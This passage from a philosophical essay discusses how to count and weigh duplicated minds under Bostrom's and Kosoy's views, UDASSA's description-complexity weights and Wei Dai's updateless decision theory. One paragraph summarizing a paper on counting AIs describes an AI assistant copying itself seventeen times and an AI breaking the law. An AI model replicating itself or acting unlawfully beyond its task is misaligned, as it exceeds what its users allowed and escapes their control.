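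Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon exchanges their matching parts one at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you never seem to move during the operation, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that this is a puzzle about which brain is you, and that there can be two experiences throughout.

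Bostrom also applied the ethical argument to an infinite universe, and Bruno, replying on a mailing list in 2008, called that version "wishful thinking". The complaint has some force, because a view about how many experiences there are could be true and have terrible consequences. It has less force when the ethical argument is used against computationalism about value, which is a claim about what matters, so judgments about copied pain are direct evidence for or against it. Adding Duplication to Kosoy and Appel's theory would not answer the argument either, because the theory allows for two experiences but the second still makes no difference to the loss.

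### Splitting a computer in two

To find out when a second experience begins, Bostrom imagined a computer that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings, and split one of its copper wires lengthwise:

1. Current flows along the wire.
2. Somebody imagines a plane along the wire's length. No current happens to cross it.
3. A thin insulating sheet takes the place of the imaginary plane.
4. Somebody cuts through the sheet and moves the two halves far apart.

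If every wire, logic gate and memory cell goes through these steps, one computer becomes two. Bostrom argued that this happens when the insulating sheet goes in, because imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving two circuits apart shouldn't create a mind if they already work separately. Before the sheet is there, current would flow across the plane if something blocked the upper half. The sheet prevents this, so each half can carry on alone and would compute something different if it received different inputs.

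This answers all of Kosoy's cases. Thicker wires don't add a copy, because the two halves of a wire can't compute separately. Two servers in the same room are still two. The machine that computes every byte twice runs one mind if it combines the results after each byte, since computing a single byte is far too simple to produce an experience. If the two calculations run separately for an hour before the machine compares them, there are two streams of experience during that hour. For cases in between, Bostrom's rule is that an experience has a duplicate if the separate stretch of circuitry would have produced that experience by itself.

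A drawback of his answer is that two worlds could have exactly the same signals in the same places and yet contain different amounts of agony, because current could have crossed the wire in only one of them. The insulating sheet does not change what any current does during the run, just as Maudlin's spare machinery never moves.

### Fractions of a mind

A poor insulator might let signals cross at random, with some probability P. There is one mind if P is 1 and two if P is 0. Bostrom considered saying that some cases in between contain 1.78 minds.

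A single unreliable computer raises the same problem. Suppose each of its gates gives the right answer only with a certain probability, and consider only lucky runs, in which every gate is right. The computer runs the program and produces an experience if its gates are almost perfectly reliable, but not if their outputs are pure chance. Bostrom found it implausible that a tiny change in reliability could eliminate the whole experience, so he concluded that a machine of intermediate reliability might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. If the experience were pain, it would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has it than when two do.

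Bostrom used the idea that experience can vary in quantity against Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips. As the neurons of Joe, the person in Chalmers's thought experiment, are replaced, the quantity of his experience could fade while the experience stays just as vivid, so he would not be wrong about what he sees.

The bridge transform produces fractions for unreliable machines too, but they are probabilities, so they never exceed 1. This example extends the earlier lamp, which is green with probability 0.8 or 0.3 depending on the program's output, by adding more lamps of the same kind that each respond to the output independently. The last column gives the worst-case expected loss for an agent that loses 10 if the program isn't running and nothing if it is.

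| Lamps | Total variation distance | Highest probability that the program is not running | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

An agent can have a reason to want more copies when each is unreliable, just as people keep backups of their photographs, but if one copy is perfectly reliable, the others have no value to the agent.

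### One life, a thousand repeats, a thousand variants

In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent asked whether running the same conscious life N times is about N times as valuable as running it once. He imagined isolated, deterministic computers that emulate a woman called Alice in rich surroundings and take any random numbers they need from the same list. Repeats would probably take fewer resources than different lives, because N copies of Alice need only one brain scan, whereas N different people need N scans. If repeats are worth as much as different lives, it is more efficient to run one person over and over.

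Suppose Alice's life is good, and that on her thirtieth birthday she receives a raffle ticket with a number from 1 to 1,000. For each number, a program returns a complete record of her life with that ticket. One agent's loss starts at 1,000 and falls by 1 for each of these programs that the world instantiates, however many times it runs. The theory doesn't allow an agent whose loss falls by 1 for every run.

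| World | Loss for the computationalist | Loss for an agent that counts runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's life with ticket 1, run once | 999 | 999 |
| The same life, run 1,000 times | 999 | 0 |
| 1,000 lives, one for each ticket | 0 | 0 |

Whether the world contains one run or 1,000 repeats, α fixes the output of one program and leaves the other 999 open. The computationalist therefore wouldn't give up anything for the repeats. It doesn't matter whether they run at the same time or one after another, because a program isn't tied to a particular time. But the computationalist would give up a great deal for different numbers on the tickets.

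These losses assume that the agent can't derive one life from another. Suppose Alice puts the ticket in a drawer and forgets it, and the agent can prove that changing the ticket's number changes nothing else. It can then derive all 1,000 records from any one of them, so a single run instantiates every program on the list, and the computationalist's loss is 0 in all three worlds. The strange preference for different tickets disappears, but only because the agent assigns one life the full value of a thousand.

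### How much a trivial difference should count

It is hard to believe that 999 further lives have no value if the tickets match but count in full if they don't. One reply is that small differences tend to grow. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) considers Bob and his perfect replica, who observe a 0 and a 1 in otherwise identical experiments. Their different memories should have at least a subtle effect on their later moods and behaviour. Likewise, a thousand Alices with different tickets may have different jobs and friends after thirty or forty years.

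That doesn't help if Alice receives the ticket one second before she dies. But an agent can still give the ticket little weight by valuing each second of her life separately. Its loss function would then refer to programs that take the state of her brain and surroundings at one second and return the state at the next. The seconds before the ticket are the same in every run, so they count once. If Alice lives for 80 years, about 2.5 billion seconds, the thousand variants add only 999 final seconds, or less than 17 minutes. If she sees the ticket at thirty and later forgets it so completely that no trace remains anywhere, the thousand lives become identical again and count as one from then on.

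The loss function can also ignore the ticket. It might fall by 1 if at least one of the thousand programs runs, which gives a loss of 999 in all three worlds. Or it might subtract 1 for the first variant and 0.01 for each of the others, so that all thousand together are worth about 11 lives. Both rules satisfy the monotonicity principle, but they bring back the problem of individuation, because the agent must say how different two lives have to be to count separately. Reducing Suffering's essay *Which Computations Do I Care About?* asks whether you could tell two of your possible brains apart "from the inside", without a mirror or an outside examiner, and this could serve as a standard. It would let an agent disregard a neuron that fires a fraction of a millisecond early, but not the ticket, because Alice can read the number.

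A suitable loss function can therefore make the ticket matter as little as anyone likes. But no loss function of this kind can rank the thousand repeats above the single run, so someone who thinks another happy Alice is good even if her life is exactly the same has to reject the theory rather than adjust it.

### Suffering that repeats exactly

The theory is harder to accept when the copied life is bad. Even under Ogren's later version, which lets suffering count as a harm, an agent that assigns a loss of 10 to an hour of agony assigns the same total loss to a thousand exact repeats of it. If somebody offered the agent a dollar for each repeat, it would accept every time, provided it valued money at all.

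An agent with this loss function may also have no reason to stop suffering that is happening now. Suppose Ann and Ben both have this loss function, and each controls a server running the same hour of agony. If Ann shuts hers down while Ben's continues, the loss remains 10. If both shut down, and the hour never runs anywhere else, the loss falls to 0. So if each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to act. On Bostrom's view, either of them could prevent an hour of agony by acting alone.

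If an agent of this kind had to run a painful test a thousand times, it would use identical inputs each time, because varying them would create new suffering. Anyone who thinks duplicates count would see no benefit in keeping the inputs identical.

The number of runs could matter even if, as a computationalist might answer, nobody inside the computer could tell whether the hour was running once or a thousand times. A hospital patient in pain can't tell how many other patients are in pain either, and nobody concludes from this that their number is unimportant.

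The problem would almost never arise with living victims, because two human brains are unlikely ever to be in exactly the same state for an hour unless the universe is so large that it contains every possible life. The theory therefore usually agrees with ordinary morality about torture. But a digital computer can repeat a run exactly whenever someone restarts it with the same inputs. Giving a computation a weight that grows with its number of copies would make the repeats count, but α doesn't contain that number.

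### Counting digital minds

Anyone estimating how many minds computers may one day run has to decide how to count duplicates. Caviola and Saad surveyed experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) and considered telling them how to distinguish one digital mind from another, but struggled to find a suitable criterion. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, reports the same difficulty with systems that can be cloned or forked. He mainly counts the separate roles that systems play for their users. If one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred people as a hundred virtual friends, he counts a hundred. By this method he estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, though he defines them by outward traits such as stable goals and doesn't claim that they feel anything.

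Kosoy's view would usually give the same answer as Shiller's about the hundred friends, because different conversations give the model different inputs. The answers would differ if two users typed exactly the same words and the model made the same random choices in reply. Shiller would count two friends in that case, but α would include only one conversation.

Other writers look for minds by considering what a system wants. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks which processes in a language model, a program trained to produce text, belong to the same mind when the model holds many conversations on chips in distant data centres. It cites Register (2025), whose work on AI systems whose welfare might matter morally treats coherent desires or values as an important criterion. The paper also leaves open the possibility that a model hosts several minds, of more than one kind.

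Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use coherent goals to count AIs for legal purposes. They open with a story in which an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and some AI involved in the work breaks the law. The copies and the original might be one agent, because they start out identical, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the right unit is whatever has a stable set of goals, since a penalty deters only if it falls on the goals that led to the offence. They say their reasoning doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. A thousand copies with the same goals could therefore count as one offender, but this wouldn't settle how many victims there would be if the copies were harmed.

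*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) asks whether deleting one copy of a system matters when millions remain, if each copy is a separate being whose welfare matters. The paper doesn't settle the question. On Kosoy's view, the deletion matters only if it prevents a computation that no other copy will ever run. On Bostrom's, it also matters if the deleted copy would have had good experiences, even if another copy has exactly the same ones.

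Shiller mentions a different measure, the total number of basic operations that the relevant systems perform, which avoids saying where one mind ends and another begins. By that measure, a machine that computes every byte twice contains about twice as much mind as one that computes every byte once.

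## Weighting computations by description complexity

Counting basic operations would give repeated suffering the extra weight that α can't represent, but someone would still have to decide which operations belong to a mind. Another proposal weights each experience according to the length of the shortest program that can pick it out. Extra copies, thick wires and far-fetched interpretations of rocks as running computations then all affect this one weight.

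The proposal is called UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, Wei Dai first suggested it on the Everything List, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Hal Finney set it out in *Summary of UDASSA*. Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in April 2011 in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, and then added a note that Dai had the idea first. By then Dai had given it up. A forum page, also called *UDASSA*, lists two long essays about it that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021.

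### The universal distribution

A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Suppose someone feeds it random bits, tossing a fair coin for each one. The universal distribution, as *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) defines it, is the output of such a machine. The coin produces any particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n, so the weight of an output x is:

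m(x) = sum, over all programs p that output x, of 2^−(length of p in bits)

No complete program for the machine is the beginning of another, so the weights of all outputs add up to at most 1. If the only programs that print x are 101 and 01100, the weight of x is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32. Most of this comes from the shorter program, so Finney approximated an output's weight by 2^−K, where K is the output's description complexity, which gives 1/8 here.

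Under the absolute self-selection assumption, a person should reason as if their present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, with probabilities given by the universal distribution. An observer-moment is a stretch of consciousness too short to contain any noticeable change. Finney admitted that this seems to suggest a person might be a table or the number 3, which also have short descriptions. He answered by considering only objects similar to ourselves in nature and complexity.

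Ann therefore can't use the weights alone to decide which computations matter. She also needs a function v that assigns zero to the number 3 and a positive value to Ben's happy afternoon. The total value is then the sum of m(x) × v(x) over all outputs x, where m(x) is the weight of x.

### A program for the world and a program to find someone in it

To weigh an experience, we first write it as a string of bits. Suppose a record of Ben's brain during one second takes a trillion bits. A program that simply contained the record would be at least that long. Finney and Christiano expected a far shorter program with two parts: a world program that computes a whole universe from its laws and starting conditions, and a locator that finds Ben's brain in the result and copies out the record. If the world program took 5,000 bits and the locator 1,000, the record would weigh about 2^−6,000, far more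 than the 2^−1,000,000,000,000 it could get at most from the program that simply contained it.

A reader objected that a universe with a pointer to a brain must be more complex than the brain alone. Christiano replied that complexity here means the length of the shortest program, and a short program can have an enormous output. But the pointer may not always be short. In a library of every possible book, a book's shelf number is about as long as the book, and the branches of a quantum multiverse might resemble such a library. The reader also wondered whether all of quantum mechanics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates, and what belongs to a mental state. If an old memory counts, it's not obvious why a notebook on the desk doesn't. Finney "strongly suspected" that the two-part programs dominate, but nobody has proved it.

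Suppose they do. The world program has K bits, and a locator needs an address of 40 bits, enough to distinguish about a trillion places. (K also covers the fixed cost of reading a brain once the locator has found it.)

| Ben's experience in the world | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| One copy with a 40-bit address | 2^−(K+40) |
| 1,024 copies, each with its own 40-bit address | 2^−(K+30) |
| 1,024 copies, one of which a 25-bit rule also finds | 2^−(K+25) |

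In the second row, 1,024 equal weights add up to 2^10 times one of them, as if the address were ten bits shorter. In the third row, a rule such as "the copy nearest the brightest star" specifies one of the copies in only 25 bits. That copy has 32 times the combined weight of the 1,024 ordinary addresses, so the other copies add only about 3 percent. Even exact copies count in UDASSA, as Finney insisted, but how much they count depends on how easily a program could already find the experience.

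This makes repeats matter in the way Ann wanted. If Alice's life runs on 1,000 computers, each with its own 40-bit address, the runs have about the same total weight whether they are identical or differ in the number on a raffle ticket. Stopping one of 1,000 identical runs of agony reduces the total weight of agony by a thousandth.

### Wires, rocks and ciphers

Christiano applied the idea to a brain simulated on a computer two atoms thick. A locator can point to either layer, so there are two addresses. If someone separates the layers to make two computers, there are still two addresses, one for each computer. If the addresses stay the same length, the total weight doesn't change, and nobody has to decide when a second mind appeared.

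By the same reasoning, a computer with wires a thousand atoms thick has about a thousand times the weight of one with wires a single atom thick. Kosoy and Bostrom disagreed about whether to count copies, but both held that thicker wires add nothing. A simulated woman who cared about the weight of her own computation would want her wires thickened, although she would never notice the difference. The effect of thickness depends on locators that point to atoms or layers. If the shortest locator lists the computers in a building and picks the third, thickness is irrelevant. Christiano claimed only that weight increases with thickness under certain circumstances.

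He concluded that simulations are no longer substrate-independent, and thought this was good. That is a large concession for a computationalist about value, because two servers could run the same program with the same outputs, and one run would still be worth more if its physical surroundings made it easier to describe.

The weights solve the problem of Putnam's rock. A locator that finds Ben's afternoon in a rock must include the mapping from the rock's states to the afternoon, which takes at least as many bits to write out as the afternoon. Any shorter program for generating the mapping could also be used to print the afternoon without the rock. The rock therefore adds almost nothing to the weight that the afternoon already has, so Ann doesn't need a rule that separates real implementations from spurious ones.

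An encrypted computation may keep a substantial share of its weight even if someone has destroyed the key. Suppose the key to the server that simulates Ben has a million bits. A locator can try every possible key and stop when the decrypted data behave like a brain. The instruction to do this is about as short for a long key as for a short one, and the time the search would take does not affect Ben's weight under the universal distribution. A locator that contained the key would be a million bits longer, which would reduce his weight to practically nothing.

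Other measures do take computation time into account. Dai argued with Jürgen Schmidhuber about one of them, the Speed Prior, which gives less weight to whatever takes longer to compute. An encrypted Ben would have almost no weight under this prior.

### From probability to caring

So far the weights have been probabilities of finding oneself in one place rather than another. Treating them as measures of how much each experience matters is a further step. Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined two universes with identical histories up to a certain time, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. A bet wins $10 in A and loses $10 in B. Weighted by measure, it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8, so the usual advice is to accept. But someone who cares only about what happens in B will refuse, and Dai saw no error in that, because measure affects a decision only if it enters the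 utility function.

Finney answered that measure has consequences for experience. In an ordinary single universe, he said, a gambler could care only about what happens if an unlikely outcome occurs, but he would usually lose. Dai replied that such gamblers would die out in a single universe, but in a multiverse they would prosper in the universes they care about. Finney responded that each of us is more likely to meet the people in the high-measure worlds, because that is what measure means. For example, running one simulated world nine times as often as another could plausibly make its inhabitants nine times as likely to experience it. Dai pointed out that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and he saw no obvious reason for them to care nine times as much.

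Dai proposed instead that all possible universes exist and none has an objective measure. In this view, an agent's measure represents how much the agent cares about each universe, and it is as subjective as the agent's other values.

Even if Finney is right about what each person should expect, his argument applies mainly to people who care about their own future experience. Ann wants to know how much Ben matters, and a probability of being Ben doesn't obviously tell her that. Christiano wanted to compare the welfare of different people by using his preferences about his own experiences. He believed that he cared only about experiences, and that he had an intuitive preference between any two probability distributions over moments he might experience himself. He admitted that this approach had many problems. It requires the weights before it can compare anyone's welfare.

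A thought experiment that Dai wrote in 2007 and later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* separates the two roles of measure. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and will support your family if you correctly guess whether a ten-sided die shows 0. If it does, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. There are ten equally weighted universes, one for each result. The one where the die shows 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. If every copy has the same weight, you should be 91 percent confident that the die shows 0. But guessing "yes" supports your family in only one of the ten universes, while guessing "no" supports them in nine. Dai would guess "no", because the number of copies makes no difference to the family.

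One commenter on the repost saw no contradiction, because the chance that you will see a 0 and the best guess for your family can be different numbers. Another questioned the 91 percent figure. If a short rule already finds the prisoner when there is only one, picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 more bits. Each copy therefore has 1/91 of the original weight, and together the copies have no more weight than the single prisoner had. Dai's point about the family holds either way, because it requires only that you can care about something other than your own observer-moments.

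In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai gave another reason for treating measure as caring. The weights on possible worlds might be:

- beliefs about which single world is real
- beliefs about which of many real worlds one inhabits
- degrees of reality
- degrees of caring

Each reading needs a set of weights chosen before any evidence, and every candidate looks arbitrary. Arbitrariness is a defect in beliefs but perhaps acceptable in values, so Dai leaned towards the last reading.

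A commenter objected that if there is no fact about which worlds count, one may as well care only about the worlds in which everything goes well. Dai replied that people don't have such preferences. Dai suggested that if you wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets after someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real, you already care more about simple worlds. The commenter answered that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and had experienced failure, which he took as evidence about the world he was in.

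Dai's reply shows that people's behavior is consistent with caring about simple worlds, but it is also consistent with ordinary beliefs about one real world. The reply also concerns the simplicity of whole worlds, so people's reluctance to buy lottery tickets doesn't show that they care less about a person whose address within a world is longer.

A similar idea appears in the philosophy of quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* argues that someone who accepts this interpretation need not be uncertain about what will happen, and can treat the probabilities as how much a rational agent cares about each future branch. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* applies this idea to worlds and moments in general. Its author says that working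 out how much to care about each one doesn't feel very different from working out one's moral values, and expects to leave most of that work to the future.

### The choice of machine

Description length depends on the machine that reads the description. Ann could build a universal machine on which the one-bit program 1 prints the record of Ben's best hour. That hour would then have at least half of the total weight.

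Defenders of the universal distribution reply that the choice of machine changes the weights by at most a constant factor. If a 100-bit program makes one machine imitate another, then every output's weight on the first machine is at least 2^−100 times its weight on the second. Finney considered the distribution a natural choice, and perhaps the only one, because it is "dominant" in this sense.

But a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. An agent that uses the weights to predict what it will see can tolerate such a factor, because it makes only a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence outweighs it. When the weights measure how much lives matter, no evidence can correct them. If Ann's machine gives Ben a thousand times the weight that another machine does, a difference of only ten bits, nothing she observes later will show that either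 weight is wrong.

The choice of machine matters less when the two lives are in the same world. Changing the machine may add 50 bits to the world program, but it adds them for everybody in that world, so the ratio between Ben's weight and his neighbour's changes only if the difference in length between their locators changes. Requiring a simple machine, to exclude contrived ones like Ann's, doesn't settle the choice, because measuring a machine's description length also requires a machine. Christiano said he had no idea how to choose, and it wasn't clear to him why there should be a good argument for any choice.

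Christiano suggested a test of the whole approach. Quantum mechanics predicts the frequencies of experimental results by the Born rule, which squares the size of each branch. He hoped that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment would follow the same rule. If it did, he would be more confident in the theory, and if not, he would tentatively reject it. He had not done the calculation when he wrote. A match would support treating the weights as probabilities, but it would not settle whether to care about observer-moments in proportion to them.

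Dai accepted that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, arguing in the 2007 messages that there are infinitely many such machines and that we don't know what a justification for preferring one would look like. If measure is a degree of caring, however, nobody has to find the right machine. Two people who choose different machines then have a moral disagreement, and neither can settle it by appealing to simplicity.

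Dai also objected that every version of the universal distribution gives zero weight to worlds that no program can compute. Much of mathematics is uncomputable, and Dai saw no way to rule out that some of it corresponds to something real. Replacing the distribution with one based on description length in set theory covered more mathematics, but raised the question of which set theory to use. Dai eventually turned to updateless decision theory, in which weights on world programs are part of an agent's preferences.

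### Remote places and bright beacons

Suppose Ben's address takes 40 bits and Cara, who lives in a distant galaxy, has a 60-bit address. Cara's experiences weigh 2^20 (about a million) times less than Ben's, so Ann should relieve Ben's headache rather than prevent half a million equally severe headaches in places like Cara's. Yet Cara's headache hurts as much as Ben's, and her own program contains no information about the length of her address. This objection to measuring value by description length seems the hardest to answer.

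An infinite universe gives some reason to accept unequal weights. If infinitely many people had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite whatever Ann did, and rescuing one more person would leave it unchanged. Under the universal distribution the total can't exceed 1, so Ann can compare any two plans. Suppose there are infinitely many rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with one person in each, and a locator consists only of the room number. In one standard format, 1 takes 1 bit and 1,000 takes 19 bits, so the person in room 1,000 has about 1/262,000 of the weight of the person in room 1. Christiano valued the finite total because it gives an answer to "how much of you is there?" even in an infinite universe.

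The problem of infinity is a good reason for weights to decline eventually, but it doesn't justify this particular decline. A hundred people in numbered rooms raise no such problem, yet the format still gives the last of them far less weight than the first. A defender can say that real locators don't use door numbers, and that in practice we don't know whose address is shorter, so we should treat people about equally. This reply makes the theory's advice more acceptable by making its weights unknowable, and it fails whenever someone finds out that one person is easier to locate than another.

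People could also change their own weights. One commenter on Christiano's post asked whether a locator could refer to "the nearest person to X", where X is an easily described landmark such as a supermassive black hole. If moving next to a landmark shortened Ann's locator from 40 bits to 25, her weight would increase by a factor of about 32,000. An altruist who accepted these weights might spend a hospital's budget on moving one happy person to such a place.

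The incentive is limited because a landmark must be easy to specify in terms of physics, and only one person can be nearest to it. "The largest billboard" probably isn't easy to specify, because a program would first need a definition of a billboard. Lowering someone's weight by hiding them is harder than raising it by advertising them. If a torturer moved Ben to an unmarked cellar, any short rule that used to find him might stop working, but a list of coordinates would still locate him in 40 bits. Hiding Ben therefore can't push his weight below 2^−(K+40). If his weight started higher, a torturer could still reduce it, and under these weights that would count as reducing the suffering.

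### Where infra-Bayesian physicalism puts simplicity

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also favours short descriptions, but only of hypotheses about the world. Within each hypothesis, neither y nor α records how many bits it would take to find a computation. Ben's and Cara's addresses therefore don't make their weights differ. Ann also gains nothing by standing next to a black hole, except through the other computations that this affects.

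The difference comes from how each theory treats the observer's location. A locator in UDASSA is a kind of bridge rule that specifies where in the physical world to read off an experience. Kosoy and Appel's theory has no bridge rules, so it has no locators whose length could be used to count copies or give less weight to strange mappings.

The choice of machine is a problem for Kosoy and Appel as well, because the lengths of their hypotheses depend on it. An agent can usually use evidence to correct for a poor choice, but not when two hypotheses agree about everything it will ever observe and differ only about which computations run in some unreachable region. If the agent cares about people in that region, it will always have to rely on the weights it initially gave the two hypotheses.

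An infra-Bayesian physicalist could still build description length into its loss function. Given a list of programs written in the same format as before, the loss might start at 1 and fall by 2^−n for each n-bit program on the list that the world instantiates. This loss obeys the monotonicity principle and would make the agent care more about simple programs than complicated ones. But a program's weight would not depend on where it runs, so it would be the same in Ben's street as in Cara's galaxy, and running the program a thousand times would count no more than running it once.

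## Updateless decision theory and preferences over mathematical facts

Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, after giving up UDASSA. Like infra-Bayesian physicalism, UDT describes an agent whose preferences are about programs. But a UDT agent cares about what certain programs would do if run, whether or not anything in the physical world runs them.

Dai asked readers to imagine that they are a decision algorithm, S, and know their own source code. Their input X is a string containing all their memories and sensory data, and they must return an output Y. Every program that calls S with input X then receives Y, and the rest of its execution depends on that value. The choice of Y also affects programs that never call S but contain something logically related to it, such as a subroutine that always returns the first bit of S's output.

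To make the choice, the agent needs a list of world programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over lists of their execution histories. Each list contains a history E1, which is a complete record of what happens in P1, a history E2 for P2, and so on. Since the agent can't work out every history, it uses a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how likely each list of histories is if S returns a given output. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

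Dai did not know how mathematical intuition should work, and used expected utility only as a placeholder until someone solved that problem. Years later Dai still knew of no rigorous formulation of UDT without serious open problems, and regarded it as a promising direction to explore.

### Two programs that depend on one answer

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

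There are two world programs, one for each result of the toss, and the agent starts with $100 in both. Both depend on what S returns when its input is "heads". The heads program calls S directly, and the tails program contains Omega's prediction of S. If the prediction is perfect and each program has a weight of one half, the results are:

| What S returns on "heads" | Final balance, heads program | Final balance, tails program | Weighted total |
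|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The UDT agent pays, even though it has seen heads and paying gains it nothing in the heads program. An agent that updates on its observations would drop the tails program, compare $0 with $100 and refuse. UDT never drops a program, which is why Dai's theory is called updateless.

In most situations, an updateless agent makes the same choices as one that updates. Suppose balls are drawn without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The world programs cover every possible order of draws. If the first ball is red, the agent's output on the input "red" affects only the orders that begin with red. In those orders, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the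 best answer is 4/9, as it is for an ordinary Bayesian. The agent doesn't have to set the weights of the other orders to zero, because its answer doesn't affect them. Counterfactual mugging is different because the answer to "heads" also affects the tails program.

Dai's original version chose an output for each input separately, which can go wrong. Suppose a world program calls S once with the input 1 and once with the input 2, and pays $10 if the outputs differ. When the agent considers the input 1 by itself, it has no reason to prefer either output unless it already knows what it will return on 2. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that solves this by choosing a whole policy at once. Before looking at its input, the algorithm considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates:

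EU(f) = sum, over all lists of histories E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here U(E) is the utility of a list of histories, and M(f, E) is the probability that mathematical intuition assigns to that list if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent picks the mapping with the highest expected utility and returns that mapping's output for its input. McAllister points out that if the agent remembers the mapping, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

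### Preferences about mathematics

A program's execution history is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 9. A UDT agent's preferences are therefore about which mathematical facts hold, and it can affect only those that depend logically on its own output. (Critics object that mathematics is fixed and leaves nothing to choose.)

Updateless decision theory accounts for physical objects through the world programs. Dai suggested viewing the universe as a program that calls S, and translating preferences about the universe into preferences about that program's history. Dai called making this translation faithful the theory's second major open problem, after mathematical uncertainty.

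Dai also suggested that an agent's list should by default cover every mathematical structure, not just the programs that might be our universe. We can't rule out that all of these structures exist physically, and we may care about some of them even if they don't. The agent would then try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

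A utility function over execution histories can't express every selfish preference. Suppose a world program runs two copies of Ann with identical inputs in two rooms. The utility function can favour the copy in the left-hand room, but it can't favour "whichever copy I am", because nothing in the history marks one of them as "I". Dai later noted that UDT assumes agents don't have such preferences rather than solving the problem they pose. A loss function in infra-Bayesian physicalism has the same limitation, since it can refer to an agent's source code but not to one particular run of it.

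### Whether the weights are beliefs

If an agent's utility is a weighted sum over programs, its choices depend only on each program's weight multiplied by its utility. Suppose one agent gives the heads and tails programs weights of 0.5 each and values every dollar at 1. Another gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8, but values a dollar at 2.5 in the heads program and 0.625 in the tails program. For both agents, a dollar in either program adds 0.5 to the total, so they make the same choices in every situation, and an observer couldn't tell from those choices which agent considers the two results equally likely.

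Evidence changes an ordinary agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The weights in UDT never change, so they may not be beliefs. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai leaned towards treating them as degrees of caring, mainly because every starting set of weights looks arbitrary. One might answer that evolution has built useful information into our genes, so the starting weights needn't be arbitrary. Dai replied that we could trust this information only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating, in which case evolution needs starting weights too.

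The caring interpretation also fits UDT, which treats updating as only an approximation that works in most situations. A commenter asked whether the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist would then be a matter of taste. Dai answered that we would have to use moral philosophy to choose the initial weights, just as we already must to choose a utility function, and that rationality still determines which decisions follow from them. Dai conceded that this adds another hard problem to those already treated as questions of "values", and that it might never be solved there.

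According to *What does probability really mean*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, many people on the forum seem to prefer the caring interpretation, though the post's author had reservations. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi gives an example that makes the interpretation uncomfortable. If somebody says there is a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, Matolcsi doesn't want to treat this like a preference for vanilla over chocolate. But he also doesn't think a formal prior can define probabilities, and considers defining them by bets instead.

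His example is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory after each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between two offers. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads. The other gives her a piece if a random number generator, run afresh at each waking, produces a number below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the offers.

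That value depends on whether eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is better than eating it once:

- If the second chocolate counts in full, the bet on heads is worth 1/2 and the generator is worth p/2 + p. These are equal when p is 1/3.
- If the second chocolate adds nothing, the generator is worth p/2 + (1 − (1 − p)²)/2, which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.382.

A Beauty who agrees with Bostrom about copies therefore has a different "probability" from one who agrees with Kosoy, although they agree about the coin and the experiment. Matolcsi concluded that for questions like this, people should ask which decision they face instead of looking for a probability. This supports UDT's focus on decisions, but it gives less support to Dai's view of the weights. Both calculations give heads a weight of 1/2 and differ only in the value of a repeated experience, so the example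 doesn't show that the 1/2 is itself a preference.

### A loss function that ignores instantiation

A UDT agent's utility resembles a physicalist loss function that depends only on y, the outputs of programs, and not on α, the facts about those outputs that the world encodes. Giving a physicalist agent such a loss function shows what α contributes to the theory.

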